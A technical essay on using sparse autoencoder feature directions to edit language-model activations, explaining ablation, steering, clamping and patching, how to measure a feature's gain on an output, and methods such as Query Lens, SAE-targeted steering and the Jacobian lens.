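# Sparse feature dictionaries as tools for intervening on language models, and where their linear predictions fail

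## The residual stream, sparse features and ways to edit them

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To do this, it first computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, whose individual entries rarely have a meaning that a person could name. A sparse feature dictionary is a large set of directions, thousands or millions of them, chosen so that each activation vector is close to a weighted sum of just a few. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable topic or property of the text, which makes them more useful than single entries for describing activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another that corresponds to errors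 in computer code.

Researchers also use the directions to intervene, adding one to the model's activations or removing it and observing how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. To use such an intervention as a tool, researchers need to predict its effect, and they usually predict that doubling the intervention will double the change. Most of the evidence on whether this prediction holds comes from open models of up to about ten billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

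### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, carries one vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for that token. Every layer then adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. After block $\ell$ the stream at one position is

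$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP layer in block $k$. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2-Small, 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, three open models that come up often in this field.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. In GPT-2, it multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a function to each entry that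 is nearly flat for negative numbers and nearly linear for large positive ones, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Llama and Gemma models compute two projections of the stream, apply a similar function to one of them, and multiply the two entry by entry.

Before each of these reads, the model normalises the stream. Llama and Gemma divide the vector by the root mean square of its $D$ entries and rescale each entry by a learned weight $w_j$:

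$$\mathrm{norm}(x)_j = w_j \, \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's entries before rescaling it. Elhage and colleagues leave this normalization out of their analysis, since one can fold it into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that depends on the vector itself. That factor matters for editing the stream, because an added vector of fixed length has less effect where the stream vector is already long.

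After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one logit per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so experiments often track the difference between two logits, such as those of "yes" and "no".

An edit in the middle of the model affects the logits in two ways. The added vector stays in the residual stream up to the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it. It also changes the input to later layers, and therefore what they add to the stream, at the same position and, through attention, at later positions.

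### Two hypotheses about what the stream contains

The case for a dictionary rests on two conjectures. One is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many meaningful properties of its input as directions in activation space, and several properties at once as a sum of their directions, each weighted by how strongly the property is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the text, and that only the step from features to the activation vector is linear.

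The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than the vector has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can contain only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are almost perpendicular. Overlap between directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, a reading along an overlapping direction also picks up part of it. If features are rare, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, so interference has little effect. Small networks trained on artificial data behave this way. One with two hidden dimensions represented only two of five features when the features were dense, but represented more of them when they were sparse.

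Undoing such packing requires a non-linear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers almost all the variance of both, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

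For real language models, both statements remain hypotheses. Templeton and colleagues called them a useful but little-tested theory, and thought it plausible that some features are curved surfaces of several dimensions rather than single directions. A dictionary that scores well doesn't settle the matter either, because Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

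### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the small network that learns the dictionary. The language model stays frozen. One records its residual-stream vectors at a chosen layer over a large body of text and trains the SAE to rewrite each vector $x$ as a sum of a few features. The encoder computes the feature activations,

$$f(x) = \phi\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),$$

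and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}.$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function that sets most entries to zero, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset in the data, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the point at which each feature switches on, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Some SAEs don't subtract $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ in the encoder, but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) notes that one can convert them to this form after training.

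Training minimises a loss with two parts. In the version of Templeton and colleagues it is the average over many vectors of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$, encourages sparsity. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty by making activations smaller and directions longer, but not increase sparsity. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The dictionaries for open models are smaller. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with 32,000 features for GPT-2-Small, about 43 times the width of its stream, and 16,000 for Gemma-2-2B, about seven times the width.

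The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity or in what they must reconstruct:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative encoder values to zero and leaves the rest of the work to the L1 penalty, which also makes the surviving activations too small.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets every value below a threshold to zero and passes larger values through unchanged.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each vector and sets the others to zero.
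- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so that the first block of features must reconstruct the vector alone, then the first two blocks together, and so on.

The first three allow no negative activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, object that this splits a two-sided property, such as male versus female, into two features. Their variant keeps the activations with the largest absolute values.

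### Four edits

An edit adds a vector $\delta$ to the stream, so that the later layers receive $x' = x + \delta$. Most experiments with a single feature $i$ use one of four kinds of edit. In the last row, $\tilde{x}$ is the stream at the same layer for another prompt.

| Edit | New vector | Added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with strength $\alpha$ | $x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$ | The same on every prompt |
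| Zero-ablation | $x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$ | Varies with the prompt; zero where the feature is inactive |
| Clamping to a value $c$ | $x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$ | Varies with the prompt |
| Patching from another prompt | $x' = x + \big(f_i(\tilde{x}) - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$ | Varies with both prompts |

All four edits move the stream along the same line and differ only in how far. Zero-ablation is clamping with $c = 0$. Clamping a feature that is inactive on the prompt is the same as steering with $\alpha = c$. Patching is clamping to a value the model produced elsewhere. This keeps that activation within its natural range, but its combination with the rest of the vector may never occur in practice.

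Papers use these terms inconsistently. Templeton and colleagues use "feature steering" to mean clamping at every token position, with $c$ usually between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum on the training data. The distinction matters for measurement. If ablating a feature has no effect on a prompt, the feature may have been absent, whereas steering changes the activations by the same amount everywhere.

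### Keeping the reconstruction error

Each formula in the table starts from the original vector $x$. A more obvious procedure would be to encode $x$, change one activation, decode, and hand the result to the next layer. For ablation that gives

$$x'_{\mathrm{rep}} = \hat{x} - f_i(x)\, d_i = x - f_i(x)\, d_i - \varepsilon(x).$$

The edit now removes the feature and also deletes everything that the dictionary failed to reproduce, so a change in the output could come from either. Even with no feature altered, the procedure changes the stream by $-\varepsilon$. This change is sizeable in practice. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, which may leave up to 35 per cent of it in the error.

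The remedy is to add only the difference that the altered activation makes. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a work on robot control, writes it in general form. With $z$ the original activations, $z'$ the altered ones and Dec the decoder,

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z).$$

The bias and all unaltered features cancel, and the error is unchanged. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses the same rule for image models, for the same reason. Templeton and colleagues split the stream into reconstruction and error and alter only the reconstruction, which is algebraically identical. Liu and colleagues subtract the contributions of a set of features directly from $x$.

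The edited and unedited reconstructions differ by exactly the feature's contribution, but comparing the model's behaviour on them measures the feature's effect in a model that has already lost $\varepsilon$. Because the later layers are non-linear, this effect may differ from the one in the intact model. Replacement at several layers makes the problem worse, because each later SAE receives a vector that the earlier replacements have already shifted. *ReSAE* (2026) describes this shift and proposes subtracting its predictable part before encoding. Replacement is still useful for testing the dictionary as a whole. If the model works much worse on $\hat{x}$ than on $x$, the dictionary lacks something that the model uses.

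### An example in two dimensions

Take a stream with two entries and a dictionary with three unit-length directions,

$$d_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6), \quad d_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6), \quad d_3 = (0,\ -1).$$

No two are perpendicular, and three directions in a plane are more than its dimensions. Let the biases be zero, the encoder take the dot product of $x$ with each direction, and $\phi$ be the ReLU. For $x = (1, 2)$ the dot products are 2, 0.4 and −2, so the activations are $f = (2,\ 0.4,\ 0)$. The decoder returns

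$$\hat{x} = 2\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2 = (1.28,\ 1.44), \qquad \varepsilon = (-0.28,\ 0.56).$$

To ablate feature 1, subtract its contribution $2\,d_1 = (1.6,\ 1.2)$ from the original vector:

$$x' = (1,\ 2) - (1.6,\ 1.2) = (-0.6,\ 0.8).$$

Decoding the altered activations instead would give $(-0.32,\ 0.24)$. Suppose the output of interest is the second entry of the stream. The proper edit lowers it by 1.2, while replacement lowers it by 1.76. The extra 0.56, nearly a third of the total, comes from the deleted error, not from feature 1.

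Steering along $d_3$ with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(1, 1)$. Clamping feature 1 to 3 gives $(1.8,\ 2.6)$, and patching in a value of 0.5 from another prompt gives $(-0.2,\ 1.1)$.

Encoding the ablated vector again gives 0 for feature 1, as intended, but feature 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.96. This is a side effect of superposition. Because $d_1$ and $d_2$ point partly against each other, feature 1 had been lowering the activation of feature 2. A later layer that reads along $d_2$ would respond to the rise, although the edit targeted only feature 1.

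### A linear sum and a proportional effect

Anyone who forecasts the result of an edit from a direction and a strength makes an assumption that the dictionary itself does not contain. Let $y$ be an output such as a logit, as a function of the stream at the edited layer. The assumption is

$$y(x + \delta) - y(x) \approx \nabla y(x) \cdot \delta,$$

where $\nabla y(x)$ is the gradient, the list of derivatives of $y$ with respect to each entry of the stream, taken at the unedited state. The right-hand side is the first-order prediction, also called the attribution. For steering it equals $\alpha\,(\nabla y \cdot d_i)$, and if $d_i$ has unit length the factor in brackets is the direction's gain at that point, which researchers average over a stated set of prompts.

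Proportionality and the linear representation hypothesis are both called linearity, but neither implies the other. The hypothesis concerns how the vector $x$ is composed, while proportionality concerns the function that the remaining layers compute from it. A network with no non-linear step after the edit would respond in exact proportion along any direction, including a random one with no meaning. Bolik and colleagues state the hypothesis in a form where the model performs non-linear operations on linearly embedded concepts, so the hypothesis does not require a proportional response.

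In the two-dimensional example, let the output be $y = \max(x_2 - 1,\ 0)$, where $x_2$ is the second entry of the stream. At $x = (1, 2)$, the output is 1 and its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1. Clamping feature 1 to 3 raises the output by 0.6, as the derivative predicts. The derivative also predicts that ablating feature 1 will lower the output by 1.2, but the output falls by only 1 because it cannot go below zero. Both edits start from the same decomposition of $x$ into features.

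On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared each feature's derivative-based attribution with the effect of ablating it and found a correlation of about 0.81, against 0.12 between the ablation effect and the feature's activation. This is good evidence that the derivative is useful for ranking features, but only for removals and on very few prompts. Clamping features to around a hundred times their maximum activation, a much larger edit, typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

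## Building a dictionary entry from a direction and a gain

A trained SAE supplies a decoder vector for each feature and the feature's activation on any prompt. Neither determines how later layers process the vector, so its effect on the output must be measured separately. A dictionary entry for intervention therefore needs a direction, the feature's usual range of activations, a chosen output, the gain on that output, and the layer, positions and prompts for which the gain holds.

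### From a trained SAE to an entry

We divide the decoder vector by its length to get the direction, $\hat d_i = d_i / \lVert d_i\rVert$, and record the length. We then run the model on a large body of text and record the feature's positive activations to get its activation range. Their median gives the size of a typical ablation, and a high percentile gives a reasonable upper limit for clamping.

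The output has to be a single number, such as the difference between two logits, or one logit minus the average over all tokens. The gain is then the slope of the output along the unit direction, averaged over $N$ prompts:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla y\big(x^{(n)}\big)\cdot \hat d_i .$$

An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction | $\hat d_i$, with an original decoder norm of 2 |
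| Activation where active | Median 3, 99th percentile 8 |
| Output | Logit of "yes" minus logit of "no" after the last token |
| Gain | 0.05 logits per unit of length |
| Place of the edit | After block 12, last token |
| Prompts | 200 yes/no questions on which the feature is active |

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) specifies most of these fields for its ranking of SAE features. It takes the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", differentiates it at the last token position of a given layer, and averages over the dataset. However, it differentiates with respect to the feature's activation, so the unit is logits per unit of activation.

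### Why a gain needs units

The reconstruction depends only on the product of activation and decoder vector, and for any positive number $c$

$$f_i\, d_i = (c f_i)\,(d_i / c).$$

If we double a feature's encoder weights and bias (and, in a JumpReLU SAE, its threshold), its activation doubles, and halving its decoder vector restores the original reconstruction. In a TopK SAE, the rescaling has to come after the $k$ largest activations are selected, so that it doesn't change which features are kept. The training loss of Templeton and colleagues doesn't fix the scale either, because its penalty contains only the product of activation and decoder norm. An activation of 3 therefore means little without the length of the decoder vector it multiplies.

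Take the feature in the table, on a prompt where its activation is 3. Its contribution to the stream has length $3 \times 2 = 6$, and the first-order prediction for ablating it is

$$\Delta y \approx -3 \times 2 \times 0.05 = -0.3 \text{ logits}.$$

Doubling the activation and halving the decoder vector gives an activation of 6 and a norm of 1. The unit direction doesn't change, so the gain is still 0.05. The prediction is still $-6 \times 1 \times 0.05 = -0.3$, because the edit is the same vector.

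The derivative with respect to the activation changes from 0.1 to 0.05 logits per unit. Combining the old derivative with the new activation would give a prediction of −0.6 logits. Multiplying the original activation by the gain but omitting the norm would give −0.15 logits.

Many SAEs, including those in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026), avoid the problem by fixing every decoder vector at unit length, so the activation is the length of the contribution. But one unit of length may be a large step in one layer and a tiny one in another, because stream vectors differ in length and the model normalises them before each read. For comparisons across layers or models, an entry should also record the typical length of the stream vector.

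### Positions and prompts

A gain measured at one token position covers an edit at that position only. If the edit adds $\alpha \hat d_i$ at every position $t$, the first-order prediction is the sum of the separate gains,

$$\Delta y \approx \alpha \sum_t \nabla_{x_t} y \cdot \hat d_i ,$$

which can be many times the gain at the last token, or of the opposite sign. Mismatches of this kind occur in practice. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computes its attributions for the last token but steers at every token, so the scores and the interventions refer to different edits.

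The choice of prompts matters for a less obvious reason. Since the slope exists along any direction at any point, one can measure a gain on prompts where the feature is absent. That number describes what adding the feature would do there, which may differ from what removing it does where it is present. Even on prompts where the feature is active, the average effect of ablation is not the average activation times the average gain. With $g_i(x)$ the gain on a single prompt,

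$$\mathbb{E}[f_i\, g_i] = \mathbb{E}[f_i]\,\mathbb{E}[g_i] + \mathrm{Cov}(f_i, g_i).$$

Suppose the example feature occurs on two prompts, with activation 1 and gain 0.09 on one, and activation 5 and gain 0.01 on the other. The averages are 3 and 0.05, as before, so multiplying them by the norm again gives a prediction of −0.3. The first-order predictions for the individual prompts are −0.18 and −0.10, which average −0.14.

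*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured both terms in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that the covariance term is of the same order of magnitude as the mean-activation term. An entry meant for ablation should therefore store the average of the per-prompt products as well as the gain. The gain alone is enough for steering because the added vector is the same on every prompt.

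### Four ways to measure the gain

| Method | What one computes | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on the unembedding | $u_y \cdot \hat d_i$ | One dot product, no text | Everything the later layers do |
| Backward pass | $\nabla y \cdot \hat d_i$ | One forward and one backward pass per prompt, for all features | Curvature of the response |
| Central difference | $\dfrac{y(x + h\hat d_i) - y(x - h\hat d_i)}{2h}$ | Two forward passes per feature and prompt | Rounding error at small $h$, curvature at large $h$ |
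| Regression | Coefficients fitted to measured effects | Thousands of steering runs | Dependence on the vectors and strengths in the training set |

In the first row, $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the chosen token, or the difference between two such vectors. Researchers call this projection the logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream, and they also apply it to decoder vectors. It covers only the direct path, so it omits the added vector's effects through later layers.

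Even for the direct path, the plain projection isn't quite the gain, because of the final normalisation. For a model that divides by the root mean square, the correct slope is

$$\frac{1}{r}\; u_y \cdot \Big( w \odot \Big[\hat d_i - \frac{x\cdot \hat d_i}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\, x\Big]\Big),$$

where $x$ is the final stream vector, $r$ its root mean square, $w$ the vector of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The normalisation removes the part of the direction that lies along $x$ and divides the rest by $r$, which varies with the prompt.

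Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid running the model by normalising each decoder vector on its own. They tested whether this matters by comparing normalised and unnormalised scores for attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, and found mean rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.985. This supports using such scores to rank features, but the scores are not logits per unit of length, and neither version uses the normalisation that the model applies to the full stream.

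The unembedding also amplifies some directions far more than others. Xiao and Wilson illustrate this with a readout that multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, so a step along the first changes the logits 100 times as much as an equal step along the second. Two features that contribute equally to the reconstruction can therefore have very different gains, even without any effect from later layers.

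A backward pass computes the gradient of one output with respect to the whole stream, including the effects of the direct path and all indirect ones. The dot product of this gradient with each feature's direction gives that feature's gain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) reports a search over nearly 600,000 features in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Measuring each ablation would have required a number of forward passes proportional to the number of features, whereas the linear approximation needed two forward passes and one backward pass.

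The saving in compute applies when there are many features and one output. For one feature and the whole vocabulary, forward-mode differentiation takes less compute, since it propagates a single direction through the later layers and returns the slope of every logit.

The derivative's main weakness is that its prediction can fail as the edit grows, because it describes an infinitesimal step. It is still clearly useful for ablations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found that gradient-based predictions matched the sign of the actual effect far more often than predictions from probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from the activations.

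Computing a central difference requires running the actual model at two points. Each pair of runs gives the change in every logit, but every feature needs its own pair. A dictionary of 16,384 features therefore needs 32,768 runs per prompt, although only the layers after the edit have to be recomputed.

If the step size $h$ is too small, rounding can erase the effect. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. With a gain of 0.05 and $h = 1$, two logits in this range would differ by only 0.1 and could round to the same value. A larger step reduces this problem but averages the slope over a wider stretch of the response curve. The central difference also cancels any part of the response that is the same in both directions, so if the output falls by equal amounts on either side, the estimated gain is zero. Comparing both runs with the unedited output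 reveals this with almost no extra computation.

A regression fits a linear map from the steering vector to the measured effect, using many runs with different vectors. Unlike the other methods, it can handle an outcome whose gradient is hard to compute, such as a property of text that the model generates over many steps. For one outcome in Gemma-2-2B, it must estimate 2,304 coefficients and an intercept, so it needs thousands of runs. The result is an average slope over the strengths and directions in the training set and may not apply to others.

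Fitted predictors also tend to be specific to a model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses statistics collected without intervention to predict how cleanly a feature will steer. The predictions worked well in GPT-2-Small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B but only weakly in Gemma-2-2B, and the most useful statistics differed with the model and dictionary. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) notes that the corpus used to fit a lens can shape which tokens it predicts. The same caution applies to lenses built from corpus-averaged Jacobians.

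The backward pass is the sensible default for most purposes, with central differences as a check on the few features someone intends to use. The projection is best kept for late layers or for models too large to run repeatedly.

### The encoder reads and the decoder writes

A feature's encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and its decoder vector determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The activation range in a dictionary entry therefore describes the encoder, while the gain describes the decoder. Steering with the encoder vector would be a different edit with its own gain.

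A feature's encoder and decoder vectors are often similar but rarely the same. Liu and Deng found a mean cosine similarity between them of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B and about 0.55 in early layers, with much lower values for Llama-3.1-8B. They then projected the encoder vector onto the token embeddings to see which tokens would activate the feature, and the decoder vector onto the unembedding to see which tokens it would promote. They call a feature semantic if the top tokens of such a projection are similar in both spelling and embedding, and the scores are concentrated on few tokens.

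In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early-layer features passed this test on the decoder side, but more than half did at the last layer. On the encoder side, pass rates were high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, pass rates for both projections were high in the early and late layers and lower in between. About a quarter of Gemma features passed on the decoder side, but this share depends heavily on the cutoffs. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 50 to 10 per cent as Liu and Deng made the cutoffs stricter. The pattern across layers changed much less, and it implies that the projection on the unembedding is nearly useless for describing early features in Llama.

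To test the decoder side, Liu and Deng ablated features and measured the change in the logit of the token that the projection ranked highest. They chose 100 semantic features in each of eight layers of two models and tested each feature on the prompt where it was most active. As a control for each one, they ablated a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had nearly the same decoder norm. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer.

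The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret. Ablation subtracts a vector whose length is the decoder norm times the activation, so features with equal norms can still produce edits of different lengths. The semantic feature was at its peak activation, while the control only had to be active, so the control edit may have been much shorter. Dividing each change by the length of the subtracted vector would separate gain from activation. At the printed precision, the control medians for Gemma-2-9B are all multiples of 1/128 of a logit, which suggests that rounding affects them.

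Liu and Deng also ablated features to test their effects on attention, which the vocabulary projections can't show. They used the weights of the next attention layer to identify features that should strongly influence where their position attends, and others that should attract attention to the position where they occur. Ablating a feature that influences where its position attends changed the attention weights there by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a control, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. For features that attract attention, the ratio was 9 to 37. The control has the same weakness as before, but that is unlikely to explain ratios in the thousands. A feature can thus affect the output by redirecting attention even if its decoder vector promotes no recognisable token.

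None of these ablations tests the encoder. Setting a feature's activation to zero removes what the feature writes but does not show why it was active. Liu and Deng point out that a claim about what a feature reads needs evidence from inputs, such as which tokens activate it.

### What Query Lens adds

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, apply derivatives to both sides. For the decoder they compute the slope of every logit with respect to the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$:

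$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i} = W_U \Big[\prod_{k>\ell} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)\Big]\, d_i ,$$

where $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ are the Jacobians of the attention and MLP layers in block $k$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and later blocks stand further to the left. The formula leaves out the final normalisation for brevity. For just two layers, with Jacobians $J^1$ and $J^2$, the product expands to

$$(I + J^2)(I + J^1) = I + J^1 + J^2 + J^2 J^1 .$$

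The identity term is the direct path to the output. In the terms $J^1$ and $J^2$, one layer responds to the feature, and its response goes straight to the output. In the last term, the second layer responds to the first layer's response. An edit after the first block of GPT-2-Small passes through 22 such layers, so the product has $2^{22}$ terms, about four million. The projection on the unembedding keeps only the identity term.

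If the projection for the example feature were 0.02 and the full derivative 0.05, the direct path would account for only −0.12 of the predicted −0.3 logits.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues clamped features to several strengths on 100 neutral sentence openings such as "Findings show that". For each feature, they collected the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking and counted how many were also in each method's top 25. The last column gives the best result from three settings in which they clamped the feature on other text and used the measured change in the logits.

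| Model | Projection only | Query Lens | Best clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 8.9% |

Including the indirect paths helped in every model, and the relative advantage was larger for features further from the output. But the improvement is modest, and the 95 per cent intervals of Query Lens and the projection overlap for the two largest models in the table. Even the best result corresponds to fewer than four of 25 tokens.

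Part of the shortfall may come from the test, which orders tokens by how many places they rise, while the derivative orders them by the change in their logits. In the test, a token that climbs from the bottom of the vocabulary to the middle counts for more than one that goes from tenth place to first.

Clamping to 1 worked best in GPT-2-Small and clamping to 10 worked best in the other three models, but these settings may not be comparable because each SAE has its own activation scale.

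For the encoder, Lee and colleagues ask which change of input token would raise a feature's activation most. In GPT-2-Small, the resulting lists of tokens contained 39 per cent of the tokens on which features were most active, but only 2 per cent of the tokens the features promoted. Ablation can't supply this evidence from inputs, which confirms that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does.

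Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own low-dimensional subspace. They used linear maps of rank 64 to approximate how GPT-2-Small's layers respond to 1,000 features per source layer. The column spaces of two maps overlapped strongly when both maps described the same responding layer. But a map's column space contains the directions in which the layer writes its response, and these are probably similar whatever the layer reads. The comparison leaves out the row space, which is the subspace the layer reads from.

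### SAE-TS, a fitted map from 2024

An earlier method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), used a regression instead of the derivative. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) wanted to predict how a steering vector affects the text a model generates. They steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 while it generated 32-token continuations. They then passed the finished text through the model again, recorded the average activation of each of the 16,384 SAE features at that layer, and subtracted the averages for unsteered text. The difference, a vector $e$ with one number per feature, is the measured effect.

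Some features promote something quite different from what activates them. One is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder vector made the model write the digits of years, and the month feature was not among the ten largest effects. This makes sense for a model that predicts the next token, since a year often follows a month.

Chalnev and colleagues collected such effects for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from a larger SAE at the same layer. The model tolerates some directions much better than others, so they set the strength of each vector separately, at the value that raised the model's loss by 0.5. They then scaled each vector $v$ to unit length and fitted

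$$\hat e = vM + b .$$

Each column $M_j$ holds the coefficients that predict the effect on feature $j$. These correspond to gains, but in a different unit from the one above. A coefficient gives the change in a feature's average activation for a vector at its own loss-matched strength. The map doesn't include this strength, so it can't predict the effect of doubling it. The intercept $b$ also breaks proportionality, because it predicts an effect even for a vector of zeros. It probably captures the average effect of steering at loss-matched strength, whatever the direction.

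To choose a vector that raises feature $j$, one could invert the map, finding the $v$ whose predicted effect is closest to a rise in feature $j$ and no change elsewhere. The standard tool for this is the pseudoinverse, a least-squares substitute for an inverse when the matrix isn't square. Chalnev and colleagues found that a simpler formula worked much better:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert},$$

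followed by scaling to unit length. The first term is the unit vector with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$. The second steers away from the average side effects.

On nine topics, this vector scored 0.36 on average, against 0.12 for the pseudoinverse. Their explanation is that the loss-matched strengths already penalise disruptive directions. Such a direction reaches the loss limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on the target is small and it gets little weight in the fitted column. A pseudoinverse also divides by the map's small singular values, which may amplify noise in the fit.

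The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which rated short continuations for whether they discussed the topic and whether they were coherent. Chalnev and colleagues multiplied the two ratings and reported the maximum over steering strengths. They compared SAE-TS with the feature's own decoder vector and with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts. The averages over the nine topics were:

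| Model | Decoder vector | CAA | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

SAE-TS was clearly ahead on seven of the nine topics in the smaller model. In the larger model, CAA beat it on four topics and roughly tied on a fifth. Much of SAE-TS's remaining advantage came from a few topics, especially London and weddings.

The intercept term may also have inflated the scores. Steering with $-Mb$ alone raised the coherence rating, and at high strength it filled nearly every continuation with proper nouns, which the rating model may have scored higher. Both steered models were base models, and the method could only target concepts for which the SAE had a feature. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B had no feature for London, so Chalnev and colleagues had to combine features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

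## Building a dictionary from average Jacobians

One can choose a dictionary's directions for their effects, instead of learning directions that reconstruct the stream and measuring their effects afterwards. Such a dictionary may reconstruct the stream badly, because a direction can have a large effect while accounting for little of the stream's variance. The Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Deep causal transcoding looks for directions that strongly change the activations of a later layer, without specifying in advance what they stand for.

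### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory of conscious access, but the measurements don't depend on that theory. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the stream vector after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. A small change to it shifts the final stream vector at the same position and at every later position $t'$. The lens averages the Jacobians that describe these shifts:

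$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average is over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to the pretraining data. The result is one square matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives $W_U J_\ell$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row $v_w$ is the lens vector of token $w$ at that layer.

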